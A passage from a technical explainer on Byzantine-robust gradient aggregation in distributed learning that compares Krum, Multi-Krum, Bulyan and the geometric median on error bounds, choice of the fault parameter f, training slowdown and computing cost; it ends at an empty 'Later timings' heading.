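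The plain geometric median can be computed without knowing f, but it still needs an honest majority in each round. In federated learning the server often contacts only a random sample of the clients, and a sample can contain a larger share of attackers than the population does. Pillutla and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all clients are corrupted, the server should sample about 700 per round for their guarantee to hold over 3.3 million rounds with 99 percent probability.

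### Guarantees compared with Krum's

The geometric median also has a finite robustness coefficient κ, the limit on a rule's squared error relative to the honest variance. Allouah and colleagues proved

κ ≤ 4 · ((n − f)/(n − 2f))².

The argument is the same as for the lemma, but it takes the honest average as the centre and replaces r with each honest vector's own distance from that centre. It shows that the geometric median's distance from the honest average is at most 2/(n − 2f) times the sum of the honest vectors' distances from it. The bound follows from squaring both sides and using the fact that the square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares.

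For n = 100 and f = 10, the geometric median's upper bound on κ is 5.06, compared with 6.56 for the version of Krum that counts one extra neighbour. For n = 20 and f = 6, Krum's bound is smaller, at 10.2 compared with 12.25. In large systems, the geometric median has the smaller bound as long as f is below about 24 percent of n. Because these are only upper bounds, they don't establish which rule has the lower κ.

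Neither coefficient goes to zero as attackers become rare. In the two-cluster arrangement that limits Krum, the geometric median also equals the value of the larger cluster, so the lower bound of 1.20 for n = 100 and f = 10 applies to both rules. With very uneven data, the geometric median can therefore ignore a large honest minority, just as Krum does.

An older guarantee for the geometric median has the same form as the 2017 condition for Krum. Xie and colleagues proved (α, f)-Byzantine resilience when

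(2n − 2f)/(n − 2f) · √(n − f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖,

where √d · σ is the noise of a whole gradient and g is the true gradient. The first fraction is C_α with α = f/n. The factor √(n − f) is what one gets by applying the lemma with r equal to the largest honest error, since that error can't exceed the root of the sum of all the squared honest errors. The bound on κ uses the mean squared error instead, so the factor disappears.

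| n | f | Geometric median, 2018 | Krum, 2017 | Geometric median, from κ | Original Krum, from κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 7.45 | 7.35 | 3.33 | 3.82 |
| 20 | 6 | 13.1 | 14.4 | 3.50 | 3.41 |
| 100 | 10 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 2.25 | 2.58 |
| 200 | 60 | 41.4 | 115 | 3.50 | 3.21 |

Each entry is the number that multiplies the noise in the condition, so smaller is better. The older constants are close to each other in the first three rows, and the newer ones are close in all four rows. The large gap between 41.4 and 115 comes from the proofs and disappears in the last two columns. In the seven-worker example, the geometric median would need batches 2.2 percent larger to meet its condition, and Krum would need batches 34 percent larger.

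The geometric median does not use f, so its bound also improves when fewer workers are faulty. With seven workers, the factor is 3.33 if two are Byzantine and 2.4 if one is.

Wu, Ling and colleagues (2019) show in *Federated Variance-Reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent with Robustness to Byzantine Attacks* that the mean squared distance between the geometric median and the true gradient is at most C_α² times the sum of the honest workers' average sampling variance and their heterogeneity, where α = q/n.

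Workers can reduce the sampling variance without larger batches. In Wu and colleagues' method, each worker stores the latest gradient for each of its training examples. When it draws an example, it computes the new gradient, subtracts that example's stored gradient, and adds the average of all its stored gradients. The result is still correct on average, and it becomes much less noisy as training converges because the old and new gradients for an example are almost equal. The remaining error in their convergence result depends on the number of Byzantine workers and on heterogeneity, which this correction can't reduce.

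### A measure on which Krum is unboundedly worse

By κ the two rules are similar. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, reach a much harsher verdict on Krum by asking how well a rule approximates the geometric median of the honest vectors, instead of their average. Their measure works as follows:

1. Compute the geometric median of every subset of n − f received vectors. Any of these subsets might be the honest one.
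2. Find the smallest ball that contains all these medians. Its radius expresses how uncertain the honest median is.
3. Divide the distance between the rule's output and the true honest median by this radius. The largest possible value of this quotient is the rule's approximation ratio.

Krum's ratio is provably unbounded. If f Byzantine workers send nothing, the server receives exactly n − f honest vectors. Only one subset of that size exists, so there is only one possible geometric median and the radius is zero. Krum must return one of the received vectors, which usually isn't the geometric median, so its distance from the median is positive and dividing by the zero radius makes the ratio infinite.

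Krum's output can be close to the honest gradients despite this result. For example, let n = 4 and f = 1, with three honest vectors forming an equilateral triangle and the fourth worker staying silent. The geometric median is the triangle's centre, and Krum returns a corner. Shrinking the triangle to a millionth of its size reduces Krum's error by the same factor, but the ratio is still infinite.

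A server that returns the exact honest average still fails this test. If five honest workers send 5, 9, 10, 12 and 15 while two others send nothing, the honest median is 10 and the honest average is 10.2. A server that returned 10.2 would have zero error in the sense of κ, but its ratio would be unbounded. This example depends on the server dropping silent workers. Blanchard and colleagues instead replace a missing message with the zero vector. The server would then have n vectors and many possible medians, so the proof would need a different example.

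Cambus and colleagues extend the result to Multi-Krum, arguing that it returns the same vector as Krum here. That isn't true in general, but the conclusion still holds because an average of several vectors also usually differs from the geometric median.

Two other rules have bounded ratios. One takes the geometric median of the tightest n − f vectors. Its output is one of the possible medians, which all lie in the same ball, so its ratio is at most 2. This rule suits a central server, but when workers exchange vectors directly, attackers can send different vectors to different workers and prevent them from ever agreeing.

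The paper's proposed rule takes the smallest box, with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, that contains all the possible medians. It intersects this box with a second one that excludes extreme values in each coordinate, and returns the midpoint of the intersection. This rule does reach agreement, but its ratio is bounded only by 2√d, which is 2,000 for a model with a million parameters. The paper's discussion of the experiments instead gives √10, or about 3.16, which does not match this formula for any realistic network.

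In the experiments, ten clients trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, and the Byzantine clients reversed the signs of their gradients. Krum and Multi-Krum did well with one attacker when the clients held similar data. When each client held at most two of the ten digits, neither reached 50 percent accuracy. With two attackers and equally uneven data, Krum reached 30 percent, Multi-Krum 39 percent and the box rule 57 percent. The median of the tightest group had the highest accuracy but was unstable, and minimum-diameter averaging failed to converge. On colour photographs, Krum reached 55 percent and Multi-Krum 64 percent, while the two median rules and their mean-based counterparts all exceeded 67 percent.

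Cambus and colleagues think the results for uneven data reflect their approximation ratios, but they also give a simpler explanation. Krum uses one client's gradient per round and their Multi-Krum averages only three, so with two digits per client, most digits are missing from any update. With two attackers among ten clients, Multi-Krum could have averaged eight gradients. In the hardest of these tests, the box rules for means and medians both reached 57 percent, so the geometric median alone can't explain the gap to Krum there.

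## Setting the fault parameter: protection against speed and accuracy

The geometric median needs no fault parameter, but the operator of Krum or Multi-Krum has to choose f without knowing how many workers are faulty. The choice affects the rule in three places. Each Krum score counts n − f − 2 neighbours, so a higher f bases the score on a smaller neighbourhood. Multi-Krum can safely average at most n − f gradients, and Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, in *AGGREGATHOR*, allow only n − f − 2. The 2017 guarantee also requires at least 2f + 3 workers. With 20 workers, the options look like this:

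| f | Neighbours in each score | Largest safe m (n − f) | Fewest workers the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 7 |
| 6 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | 19 |

A higher f also makes the noise condition harder to meet. With 20 workers, the bound on κ for the original Krum implies that raising f from 2 to 8 requires batches 3.3 times larger.

### When f is too low

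Suppose an operator sets f = 2 for seven workers, but three of them are Byzantine and all send 6. The four honest workers send 9, 10, 12 and 14, with a mean of 11.25. Each worker's score is the sum of the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours. A copy of 6 has the two other copies at distance 0 and the value 9 at distance 3, so its score is 9. The lowest honest score is 17, for the worker that sent 12. Krum therefore returns 6, which is below every honest value.

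The damage in this example is limited, because if the three attackers send identical values below about 4.9, the squared distance to 9 exceeds 17 and Krum does not select their value. The original Krum counts one neighbour fewer than the version that Bareilles and colleagues analyse, so with the parameter set to f it produces the same ranking as their version does with f + 1. Their upper bound on κ therefore covers the original rule against f + 1 attackers, one more than the parameter specifies, provided that n > 2f + 2, which is also the 2017 condition.

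This slack is limited because each score leaves out only f + 1 vectors. If f + 2 attackers send extremely distant vectors, every honest score has to include at least one of them, and another attacker can exploit this just as two colluders exploit the rule that counts all distances. With f = 0, Flower's default, three attackers among seven workers are enough for this attack. If one sends −1,000 and two send −10,000, while the honest workers send the same values as before, then the score of −1,000 is about 85 million and the lowest honest score is about 101 million, so Krum returns −1,000.

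Multi-Krum with m = n − f cannot tolerate more than f attackers, because f + 1 would leave too few honest gradients to fill the m places. If f = 2 and three of the seven workers send −1,000, averaging n − f = 5 gradients gives −191. Averaging n − f − 2 = 3 gradients gives 10.33, because the four honest workers supply enough gradients.

Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for every f, there is a rule with a finite κ against f attackers whose error has no limit against f + 1. Their example is the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, which discards the f largest and the f smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. If f + 1 workers send the same enormous value, one copy remains and can move the average anywhere.

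They also proved that the resulting error can make training diverge. For any f below q, with q below n/2, they construct a robust rule, a set of loss functions and an attack for which both the loss and the average squared gradient grow without limit, from any starting point and with any constant learning rate. Ordinary gradient descent with a suitable learning rate would reach the minimum of these loss functions. The theorem shows only that some robust rule can diverge, so it does not establish that Krum diverges whenever f is one too low.

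### When f is too high

The guarantee still holds if the number of attackers is overestimated. Chen and colleagues show that a rule with coefficient κ against f attackers controls error at least as well against any smaller number. The drawback is that the rule must be set up to ignore f workers, even if they are honest.

The argument extends the earlier proof with zeros and ones, in which f workers send 1 and the rule has to return 0. If only q workers are Byzantine, all of them among those that sent 0, the honest mean is f/(n − q), and dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives

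κ ≥ f/(n − q − f).

When q attackers are present, this lower bound applies to every rule that can withstand f attackers. For n = 20 and q = 0, the bound is 0.11 if the operator sets f = 2 and 0.43 if f = 6. With f = 6, six honest workers with unusual data may have no influence on the result, even though nobody is attacking.

For Krum, Chen and colleagues prove the upper bound

κ ≤ 6(n − q)/(n − q − f).

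With n = 20 and f = 6, the bound on κ for plain Krum is 10.5 if six workers are Byzantine (q = 6) and 8.57 if none are (q = 0). It never falls below 6, however small f is. Replacing each vector with the average of its n − f nearest vectors before applying Krum gives κ ≤ 84f/(n − q − f), which is proportional to f/(n − q − f) and so has no such floor. Because of the factor of 84, this improves on the bound for plain Krum only if f is below (n − q)/14, which with 20 honest workers means f = 1.

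Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that when there are no attackers, the worst-case error of a robust rule increases with the number of Byzantine workers it can withstand. They also proved tight lower bounds on how well gradient descent can converge with such a rule in this setting. Chen and colleagues list the coefficients from that paper, which for q = 0 are f/(n − f) for the trimmed mean and 1 for the geometric median.

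Multi-Krum with m = n − f also achieves the bound f/(n − f) when all workers are honest, because the total deviation of the gradients it keeps can be no larger than that of the f it discards. The next table compares the rules for 20 honest workers, giving upper bounds on the squared error as multiples of the variance of the honest gradients.

| Rule, with no attackers | f = 2 | f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
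| Best possible for any rule | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Geometric median (does not use f) | at most 1 | at most 1 |
| Krum | between 0.82 and 6.67 | between 0.82 and 8.57 |

The lower figure for Krum comes from 11 workers sending 0 and nine sending 1. Krum returns 0 for every f from 0 to 8, so a smaller f doesn't help here. Multi-Krum benefits much more from an accurate f, because it can average more gradients.

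### The floor under the training error

The error of a single round matters less if later rounds correct it, but when workers hold different data, the same error can recur in every round. Let ζ² again be a limit on the mean squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their average. Chen and colleagues prove that for any robust rule there are loss functions for which the model either never moves or has a long-run average squared gradient of at least

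ζ² · f/(n − q − f).

In one construction, f honest workers have losses that are lowest at −1, and everyone else's losses are lowest at 0. The Byzantine workers follow the training procedure. The rule has to follow the n − f identical workers, so a run that converges ends at 0, while the honest workers' average loss is lowest between −1 and 0. With n = 20, q = 0 and ζ² = 4, the gradient of that average loss at 0 has a length of 0.67 for f = 2 and 1.31 for f = 6, and more rounds do not reduce it.

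The average squared gradient also has a proven upper bound of 90κζ², plus terms that vanish with enough rounds. For Krum with f = 6 and no attackers, the upper bound is 771ζ² and the lower bound is 0.43ζ². Part of the gap comes from the large constant, which covers clients that take several gradient steps between rounds. The earlier bound for one step per round, 4κζ², gives 34ζ². These bounds vanish if all workers hold the same data, so in this theory an excessive f then no longer limits the final accuracy.

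Differences between workers can also increase with the length of the gradient. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, therefore limit the mean squared distance by ζ² + B²‖∇Q‖², where B² measures this increase. No algorithm can then give a useful guarantee unless

f/n ≤ 1/(2 + B²).

At most a third of the workers can be Byzantine if B² = 1 (six out of 20), and at most a fifth if B² = 3 (four out of 20). Krum's formula allows f = 8 for 20 workers, but with data this uneven, that setting offers no protection against eight attackers.

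Their convergence result for gradient descent with a robust rule also requires κB² < 1. With Krum's bound of 10.5 for n = 20 and f = q = 6, B² would have to be below 0.095. (Gaucher and colleagues print a larger constant for Krum, 6(1 + 6f/(n − 2f)), where Allouah and colleagues and Chen and colleagues have 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). The larger one would give 33 here.)

### An experiment with 16 clients

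Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of error on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They divided 50,000 training images equally among 16 clients and trained ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network. In the most uneven setting, class proportions differed sharply between clients. The Byzantine clients uploaded random vectors. The server used the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, not Krum, so the results show how one robust rule depends on f but do not measure Krum's accuracy.

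| f | Uneven data, q = 0 | Uneven data, q = 4 | Nearly even data, q = 0 | Nearly even data, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 10.0% | 80.2% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 11.5% | 78.3% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 54.6% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 49.8% | 77.7% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 77.9% | 74.0% |

With four attackers and uneven data, setting f one too low reduces accuracy from 54.6 to 11.5 percent, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Setting it one too high reduces accuracy by about five percentage points. The loss from setting f too high depends strongly on the data. Without attackers, raising f from 0 to 7 reduces accuracy by 22 points when the data are uneven and by about two when they are nearly even.

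Accuracy does not always follow the worst-case theory. At f = 4 with uneven data, accuracy is higher with four attackers than with none, although the lower bound f/(n − q − f) rises from 0.33 to 0.5. This is probably because the random vectors often have the most extreme values in a coordinate, so the trimmed mean discards them and keeps more of the honest values. Attackers who sent less conspicuous vectors would probably have done more harm.

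The rate of decline may not carry over to Krum. The trimmed mean is the plain average of all 16 clients at f = 0, but averages only two values per coordinate at f = 7. Krum uses one client's vector at every f, so it lacks the benefit of averaging even at f = 0 and has less to lose as f rises. Multi-Krum with m = n − f would fall between them, going from 16 clients at f = 0 to ten at f = 6, the highest f that Krum's guarantee allows for 16 workers.

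### How many more steps Multi-Krum needs

Even when all workers hold the same data, a high f can slow training because Multi-Krum then averages fewer gradients, which makes the result noisier. Three papers from the group behind Krum give different formulas for this slowdown in runs without attackers, all with m = n − f − 2. *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2019) gives a slowdown of at least the order of m/n. *Supplementary proofs* gives √(m/n), and the later paper by El-Mhamdi and colleagues gives m/n again.

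The two formulas describe different quantities. When sampling noise limits progress, the error remaining after T steps is typically proportional to 1/√(mT), so it depends on the total number of gradients that the server has used. Plain averaging uses n gradients per step, which gives two comparisons:

- After the same number of steps, the error of plain averaging is √(m/n) times the error of Multi-Krum.
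- To reach the same error, plain averaging needs m/n times as many steps as Multi-Krum.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues define slowdown as the number of steps averaging takes divided by the number the other rule takes, and m/n is correct under that definition. *Supplementary proofs* derives its formula from a convergence rate of 1/√m, which describes the error after the same number of steps, although its abstract presents the result as a difference in speed. In both cases, a slowdown of 1 means no loss, and smaller numbers are worse.

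For 20 honest workers, the formulas give:

| Rule | m | m/n | Steps needed if averaging takes 1,000 | √(m/n) | Error after equal steps, relative to averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum, f = 2 | 16 | 0.80 | 1,250 | 0.89 | 1.12 times |
| Multi-Krum, f = 6 | 12 | 0.60 | 1,667 | 0.77 | 1.29 times |
| Krum, any f | 1 | 0.05 | 20,000 | 0.22 | 4.47 times |

Raising f from 2 to 6 therefore requires a third more steps. If the operator uses m = n − f instead, the two settings take 1,111 and 1,429 steps, a slightly smaller increase.

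These estimates may not match a particular run. The published proofs of the slowdown are short and rely on the standard convergence rate for averages of independent gradients. When the true gradient is much larger than the noise, as it can be early in training or with large batches, averaging more gradients saves few steps. The m gradients with the lowest scores are also not quite independent, because the rule selects them for being close to others. With skewed gradients, as in the earlier example of mostly zeros, this selection also biases the average.

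The last row of the table holds for every f, since Krum always returns a single gradient. Lowering f therefore reduces protection without making Krum faster. El-Mhamdi and colleagues criticise existing rules for this and argue that an operator who accepts a lower f should get faster training in return. Multi-Krum provides this if m rises as f falls, but an operator who sets m by hand has to raise it separately.

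### What the 2017 experiments measured

In the conference paper that introduced Krum, Blanchard and colleagues trained models on two small datasets, one of 4,601 e-mails for spam filtering and the other, MNIST, of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Honest workers computed each gradient from a batch of only three examples. Krum lagged far behind plain averaging when there were no Byzantine workers, but did better than averaging when a third of the workers were Byzantine.

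A further experiment measured what the paper called the cost of resilience by comparing errors at round 500 for different batch sizes. A single gradient is about 5.8 times as noisy with three examples per batch as with 100, and Krum does not reduce this noise. Another experiment tested Multi-Krum with m = n − f.

In published reviews, conference reviewers questioned how much these results establish. One asked whether the difference between Krum and averaging is bounded and how much performance an operator must give up to use Krum. The slowdown formulas later gave a partial answer.

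A second reviewer objected that both datasets fit easily on one machine, that the paper gave no reason for batches of three, and that round 500 is early in training. Krum uses one worker's batch per round, so at 100 examples per batch it has used 50,000 examples by round 500, less than one pass through MNIST. Averaging uses every worker's batch, so it has used n times as many. A comparison at round 500 shows how quickly each rule learns at first, but Krum might narrow the gap later.

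The same reviewer called m = n − f a "strongly omniscient choice" because the operator does not know the number of attackers, and asked for results with other values of m. The server can compute n − f from the preset f without knowing how many workers are attackers. But if f equals the actual number of attackers, as the reviewer assumed, the experiment shows Multi-Krum at its best. It does not show what happens when the operator's guess is wrong, and the seven-worker example above suggests that m = n − f is the riskiest setting in that case.

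The third reviewer voted against the paper because Krum lost a lot of accuracy without attacks and seemed to help only when a third of the workers were Byzantine, a rate the reviewer considered unrealistically high. Krum can help at lower rates, however, because a single hostile worker can control an average. The objection is stronger for accidental faults, which may be small enough for averaging to tolerate. An operator who expects only such faults has little reason to accept Krum's slower training.

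### Choosing a value

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe f as a contract between the system's designer and its user. The rule is safe as long as the number of Byzantine workers does not exceed f, and choosing the right f is a separate problem. In their version, El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui give the example of a data centre where about 1 percent of the machines fail each day. They suggest f = 0.01n, which leaves training at about 99 percent of the speed of averaging.

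That choice sets f to the average number of failures, which the actual number often exceeds. Suppose each of 100 workers independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty on a given day. More than one worker is faulty on 26 percent of days. With 1,000 workers and f = 10, the number of faulty workers exceeds f on about 42 percent of days. For 100 workers, f = 5 is much safer, because more than five are faulty on only about one day in 1,900. The slowdown formula implies that Multi-Krum then needs only about 4 percent more steps than with f = 1.

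This calculation has to use the number of machines faulty at the same time. If a faulty machine stays in service for three days before anyone notices, a daily failure rate of 1 percent means that about 3 percent are faulty at any moment. Failures can also share a cause, such as a buggy software update, and the independence assumption then makes f too low. A historical failure rate is of little use for deliberate attacks. An operator could instead count the workers one outside party might control and set f to at least that number.

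In federated learning, f also has to allow for chance variation in the number of Byzantine clients sampled each round. If a tenth of a large population is Byzantine and the server samples 20 clients per round, the average sample contains two Byzantine clients. With f = 2, the sample contains more than f Byzantine clients in 32 percent of rounds. This falls to about 0.24 percent with f = 6 and to less than 0.01 percent with f = 8, the highest value allowed for 20 workers.

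Chen and colleagues recommend keeping f as close to q as possible without going below it. In practice the operator is uncertain about q, and in their experiment underestimating it did far more harm than overestimating it by the same amount. Setting f somewhat too high is therefore reasonable, especially if the workers hold similar data. When their data differ greatly, each extra unit of f may exclude an honest worker whose data no other worker has, so a better estimate of the number of attackers is more useful.

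An operator with some trusted test data can also try several values of f. In the experiment, accuracy jumped once f reached the actual number of attackers, so a failed run is a reason to raise f. A successful run is weaker evidence that f is high enough, because hostile workers may behave honestly during the trial and attack later.

With rules that have no fault parameter, such as the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median, an operator cannot set f too low, but these rules do not avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from overestimating it. The lower bound above applies to them with f set to the largest minority, which is nine of 20 workers. Their squared error can therefore reach at least 9/11 (0.82) of the honest variance, even if every worker is honest. An operator who can reliably rule out more than two faults can reduce that worst case to 0.11 by using Multi-Krum with f = 2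 and m = 18.

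## Estimating the computing cost

A robust rule can require more training rounds and makes each round longer. Krum compares every pair of gradients, so its work grows with the square of the number of workers. This extra work matters less when the workers take longer to compute their gradients and send them to the server.

### Counting Krum's operations

Blanchard and colleagues derive Krum's running time by following the server through one round. They use O notation, which gives the rate of growth and ignores constant factors:

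1. For each worker, the server computes the squared distances to all the other gradients. One distance takes O(d), so this step takes O(nd) per worker and O(n²d) in total.
2. The server sorts each worker's distances, which takes O(n log n) per worker and O(n² log n) in total.
3. It adds up the nearest n − f − 2 distances. These are single numbers, so this takes O(n) per worker and O(n²) in total.
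4. It finds the lowest of the n scores, which takes O(n).

Krum's total running time is O(n²(d + log n)). The 2017 proof allows O(nd) per worker for the third step and adds one distance too many, but neither slip changes the total. For 1,000 workers, log₂ n is about 10, which is negligible next to a d in the millions, so in practice Krum's time is quadratic in the number of workers and linear in the size of the model.

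The constants are easy to work out. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each needs a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition per coordinate, or about 3d operations. Averaging takes about nd operations, so Krum takes

1.5(n − 1)

times as many. This is 28.5 for 20 workers and about 1,500 for 1,000.

The ratio of an O(n²d) cost to the O(nd) cost of averaging grows with the number of workers, n, but doesn't depend on the model size, d, so a larger model does not bring the two closer. Damaskinos and colleagues nevertheless describe the two costs as essentially the same when d is much larger than n. El-Mhamdi and colleagues likewise give the cost of Multi-Bulyan as O(d), "like averaging", which treats the number of workers as a constant.

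### Reusing the distances

One-pass Multi-Krum adds little computation to Krum, because it only averages m gradients at the end. Bulyan and the original form of Multi-Krum run Krum again after removing each gradient it selects. The distances between the remaining gradients stay the same, so the server needs to compute them only once.

Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, so a program that recomputes the distances between gradients on every run does far more work than necessary. With n = 20 and f = 4, Bulyan runs Krum on 20 gradients, then on 19, and so on down to nine. Recomputing takes 1,246 distances instead of 190, or 6.6 times as many. With n = 1,000 and f = 200, it takes 312 times as many. Recomputing takes O(n³d) time if f is a fixed share of the workers.

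If the server stores the distances, each removal takes one subtraction per remaining worker. Krum counts one fewer neighbour when there is one fewer gradient, so every score loses one term. If the winner was among a worker's counted neighbours, the server subtracts the distance to the winner. Otherwise it subtracts the distance to that worker's farthest counted neighbour. In the seven-worker example, the gradient 10 has a score of 1 + 4 + 16 = 21. After the server removes the winner, 12, the score falls to 21 − 4 = 17.

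Both AggregaThor, the training system that Damaskinos and colleagues built, and the Multi-Bulyan code of El-Mhamdi and colleagues compute the distances only once.

### The geometric median and other rules

A Weiszfeld step takes about 3*nd* operations for the distances and 2*nd* for the weighted average, so the number of operations grows only linearly with *n*. Pillutla and colleagues use three steps, as does *FedSECA* (2024) in its experiments. Three steps take as many operations as 15 averages, which is fewer than Krum takes with 12 or more workers. With five steps, the geometric median takes fewer operations than Krum with 18 or more workers.

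A bad starting point can require many more steps. In that case the server can compute all the pairwise distances once and take the remaining steps without touching the full gradients. If the guess z is a weighted average of the gradients, with weights wⱼ that add up to 1, and Dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between gradients i and j, then

‖z − Vᵢ‖² = Σⱼ wⱼDᵢⱼ − ½ Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼwₖDⱼₖ.

The geometric median then costs about as much as Krum, however many steps it takes.

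According to *Improving (α, f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation* (2025), GeoMed selects the medoid to avoid the heavy computation that the geometric median requires. But finding the medoid directly requires computing all the pairwise distances between gradients, as Krum does. This takes less computation than three Weiszfeld steps only when there are ten workers or fewer.

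The next table gives approximate operation counts as multiples of the cost of averaging, with a fifth of the workers assumed to be Byzantine.

| Rule | General formula | n = 20 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean, by sorting | log₂ n | 4 | 10 |
| Geometric median, three steps | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Krum or medoid | 1.5(n − 1) | 28.5 | 1,500 |
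| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | 1.5(n − 1) + m/n | 29 | 1,500 |
| Bulyan, distances reused | 1.5(n − 1) plus a median per coordinate | about 30 | about 1,500 |
| Bulyan, distances recomputed | grows like n² | 190 | 470,000 |
| Minimum-diameter averaging | 1.5(n − 1) plus the subset search | about 30 | impossible |

The subset search uses stored distances, so the time it takes doesn't depend on d. For n = 20 and f = 4, checking all 4,845 subsets takes less than a million comparisons. With few workers and a large model, minimum-diameter averaging therefore requires about as much computation as Krum.

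### When arithmetic is the obstacle

The server's computation matters only if it is large compared with the workers'. By a common estimate, computing a language model's gradient takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). For a model with a billion parameters, a worker processing 100,000 tokens therefore performs 6 × 10¹⁴ operations. Krum with 20 workers takes 5.7 × 10¹¹ operations, or about 0.1 percent of one worker's computation.

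More generally, if each worker processes B tokens per round, Krum's work as a share of one worker's is

n(n − 1)/(4B).

The ratio of Krum's computation to one worker's gradient computation does not depend on the size of the model. At 100,000 tokens per worker, the ratio reaches 1 percent with 64 workers, 10 percent with 200 and 100 percent with about 630. With 1,000 workers, a server as fast as one worker would spend 2.5 times as long on Krum as the workers spend on their gradients, and the workers would be idle while it ran. Smaller batches also raise the ratio, which is almost 10 percent with only 20 workers at 1,000 tokens each.

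Several servers can share the work of computing Krum's pairwise distances, because a squared distance is a sum over coordinates. Each server computes partial sums over one block of coordinates from all the gradients, and one of the servers adds them up. The operator has to trust all these servers, since a false partial sum could change which gradient Krum selects.

### When memory and communication are the obstacle

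With few workers and large batches, the arithmetic takes little time, but storing the gradients can still take a lot of memory. Twenty gradients of a billion 32-bit coordinates each occupy 80 GB. An averaging server needs only a few gigabytes because it can add each gradient to a running total and then discard it. *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* points out that Multi-Krum cannot do this, because a later gradient can change which earlier ones belong in the average.

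The server can use less memory by reading the same block of coordinates from every gradient, adding that block's contribution to the distances, and moving on to the next block. It still has to keep the gradients on disk or ask the selected workers to resend theirs. A Byzantine worker could send a different gradient when asked again, so the server should store a cryptographic hash of each gradient when it first arrives.

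Transferring the data can take even longer. Over a single 10-gigabit link, 80 GB takes 64 seconds, while a processor that performs 10¹³ operations per second could in principle do Krum's arithmetic in 0.06 seconds. If the workers compute an average by passing partial sums around a ring, each machine sends less than 8 GB, which takes about six seconds. Krum can't use partial sums of gradients because it must compare individual vectors.

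Compressing each gradient can reduce both costs. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) describes the count sketch, which assigns every coordinate to one of w buckets and adds it there with a random sign. The squared length of the difference between two sketches estimates the squared distance between the gradients, with a relative variance of about 1/w. With 10,000 buckets, the typical error is about 1 percent. For 1,000 workers and a billion parameters, making the sketches takes about twice as many operations as averaging the gradients, and comparing the sketches adds almost none. Computing the exact distances would take 1,500 times as many operations as averaging.

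If workers send their sketches first, the server can request full gradients only from those it selects. But an attacker who knows the buckets and signs can change two coordinates in the same bucket so that the changes cancel, leaving the sketch the same however large they are. The server can avoid this problem by receiving the full gradients and then sketching them with secret random signs and buckets, but this saves only arithmetic, not communication.

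### What AggregaThor measured in 2019

Operation counts don't translate directly into running times. Damaskinos and colleagues made an early measurement of a complete system, AggregaThor, which they built on the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. TensorFlow allowed any machine in the cluster to run operations on any other, so a Byzantine worker could overwrite the model's parameters directly, whatever the aggregation rule. AggregaThor's parameter server rejects such requests. Its aggregation rules also handle gradients that contain infinite or undefined values, which could otherwise make the distances between gradients meaningless.

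The tests used 19 workers and one server, each with two eight-core processors, on a 10-gigabit network. The workers trained a network of 1.75 million parameters to classify small colour photographs, with f = 4 and no attackers. Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. AggregaThor took 7 percent longer with plain averaging, 19 percent longer with Multi-Krum and 43 percent longer with Bulyan. Multi-Krum itself therefore adds about 11 percent to the time AggregaThor takes with plain averaging, and the rest of the slowdown comes from the framework.

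Aggregation took up 27 percent of the run time with Multi-Krum, 35 percent with the coordinate-wise median and 52 percent with Bulyan. If the rest of the round took equally long under each rule, a round with Bulyan lasted about 1.5 times as long as one with Multi-Krum. However, the times to half accuracy differ only by a factor of 1.2. Damaskinos and colleagues interpret the 19 and 43 percent as computing overhead, but these figures probably reflect other effects too.

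Multi-Krum's 27 percent is also far more than one would expect from the operation count. With 19 workers, computing the distances takes about 0.9 billion operations. Judging by the network's layers, one worker's gradient on a batch of 250 images takes about 50 billion, so the distances require only about 2 percent as many. A likely reason for the gap is that computing a distance involves very few operations on each number read from memory, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

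Damaskinos and colleagues expect aggregation's share of the time to fall for larger models. It falls only if those models need more operations per parameter to compute the gradient, because aggregation time also grows with the number of parameters, d. In their test with ResNet-50, a much larger image-recognition network, computing the gradients took far longer than aggregating them, and both robust rules scaled better with additional workers.

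The system also processed more gradients per second when f was higher. Damaskinos and colleagues attribute this to each score using fewer neighbours and Bulyan needing fewer runs. Multi-Krum computes the same number of distances for every f, so the operation count predicts almost no gain. DRACO, which has workers repeat one another's computations, was at least ten times slower than the TensorFlow-based systems.

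A robust rule can also save time on an unreliable network. Because it tolerates f corrupted gradients, f workers can use a fast protocol that doesn't resend lost data. In a test with 10 percent of packets artificially dropped and f = 8, the maximum for 19 workers, AggregaThor reached 30 percent accuracy more than six times faster than TensorFlow with its usual reliable protocol. But every unreliable link counts towards f, so a system with eight of them has no protection against attackers on the other links.

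### Later timings

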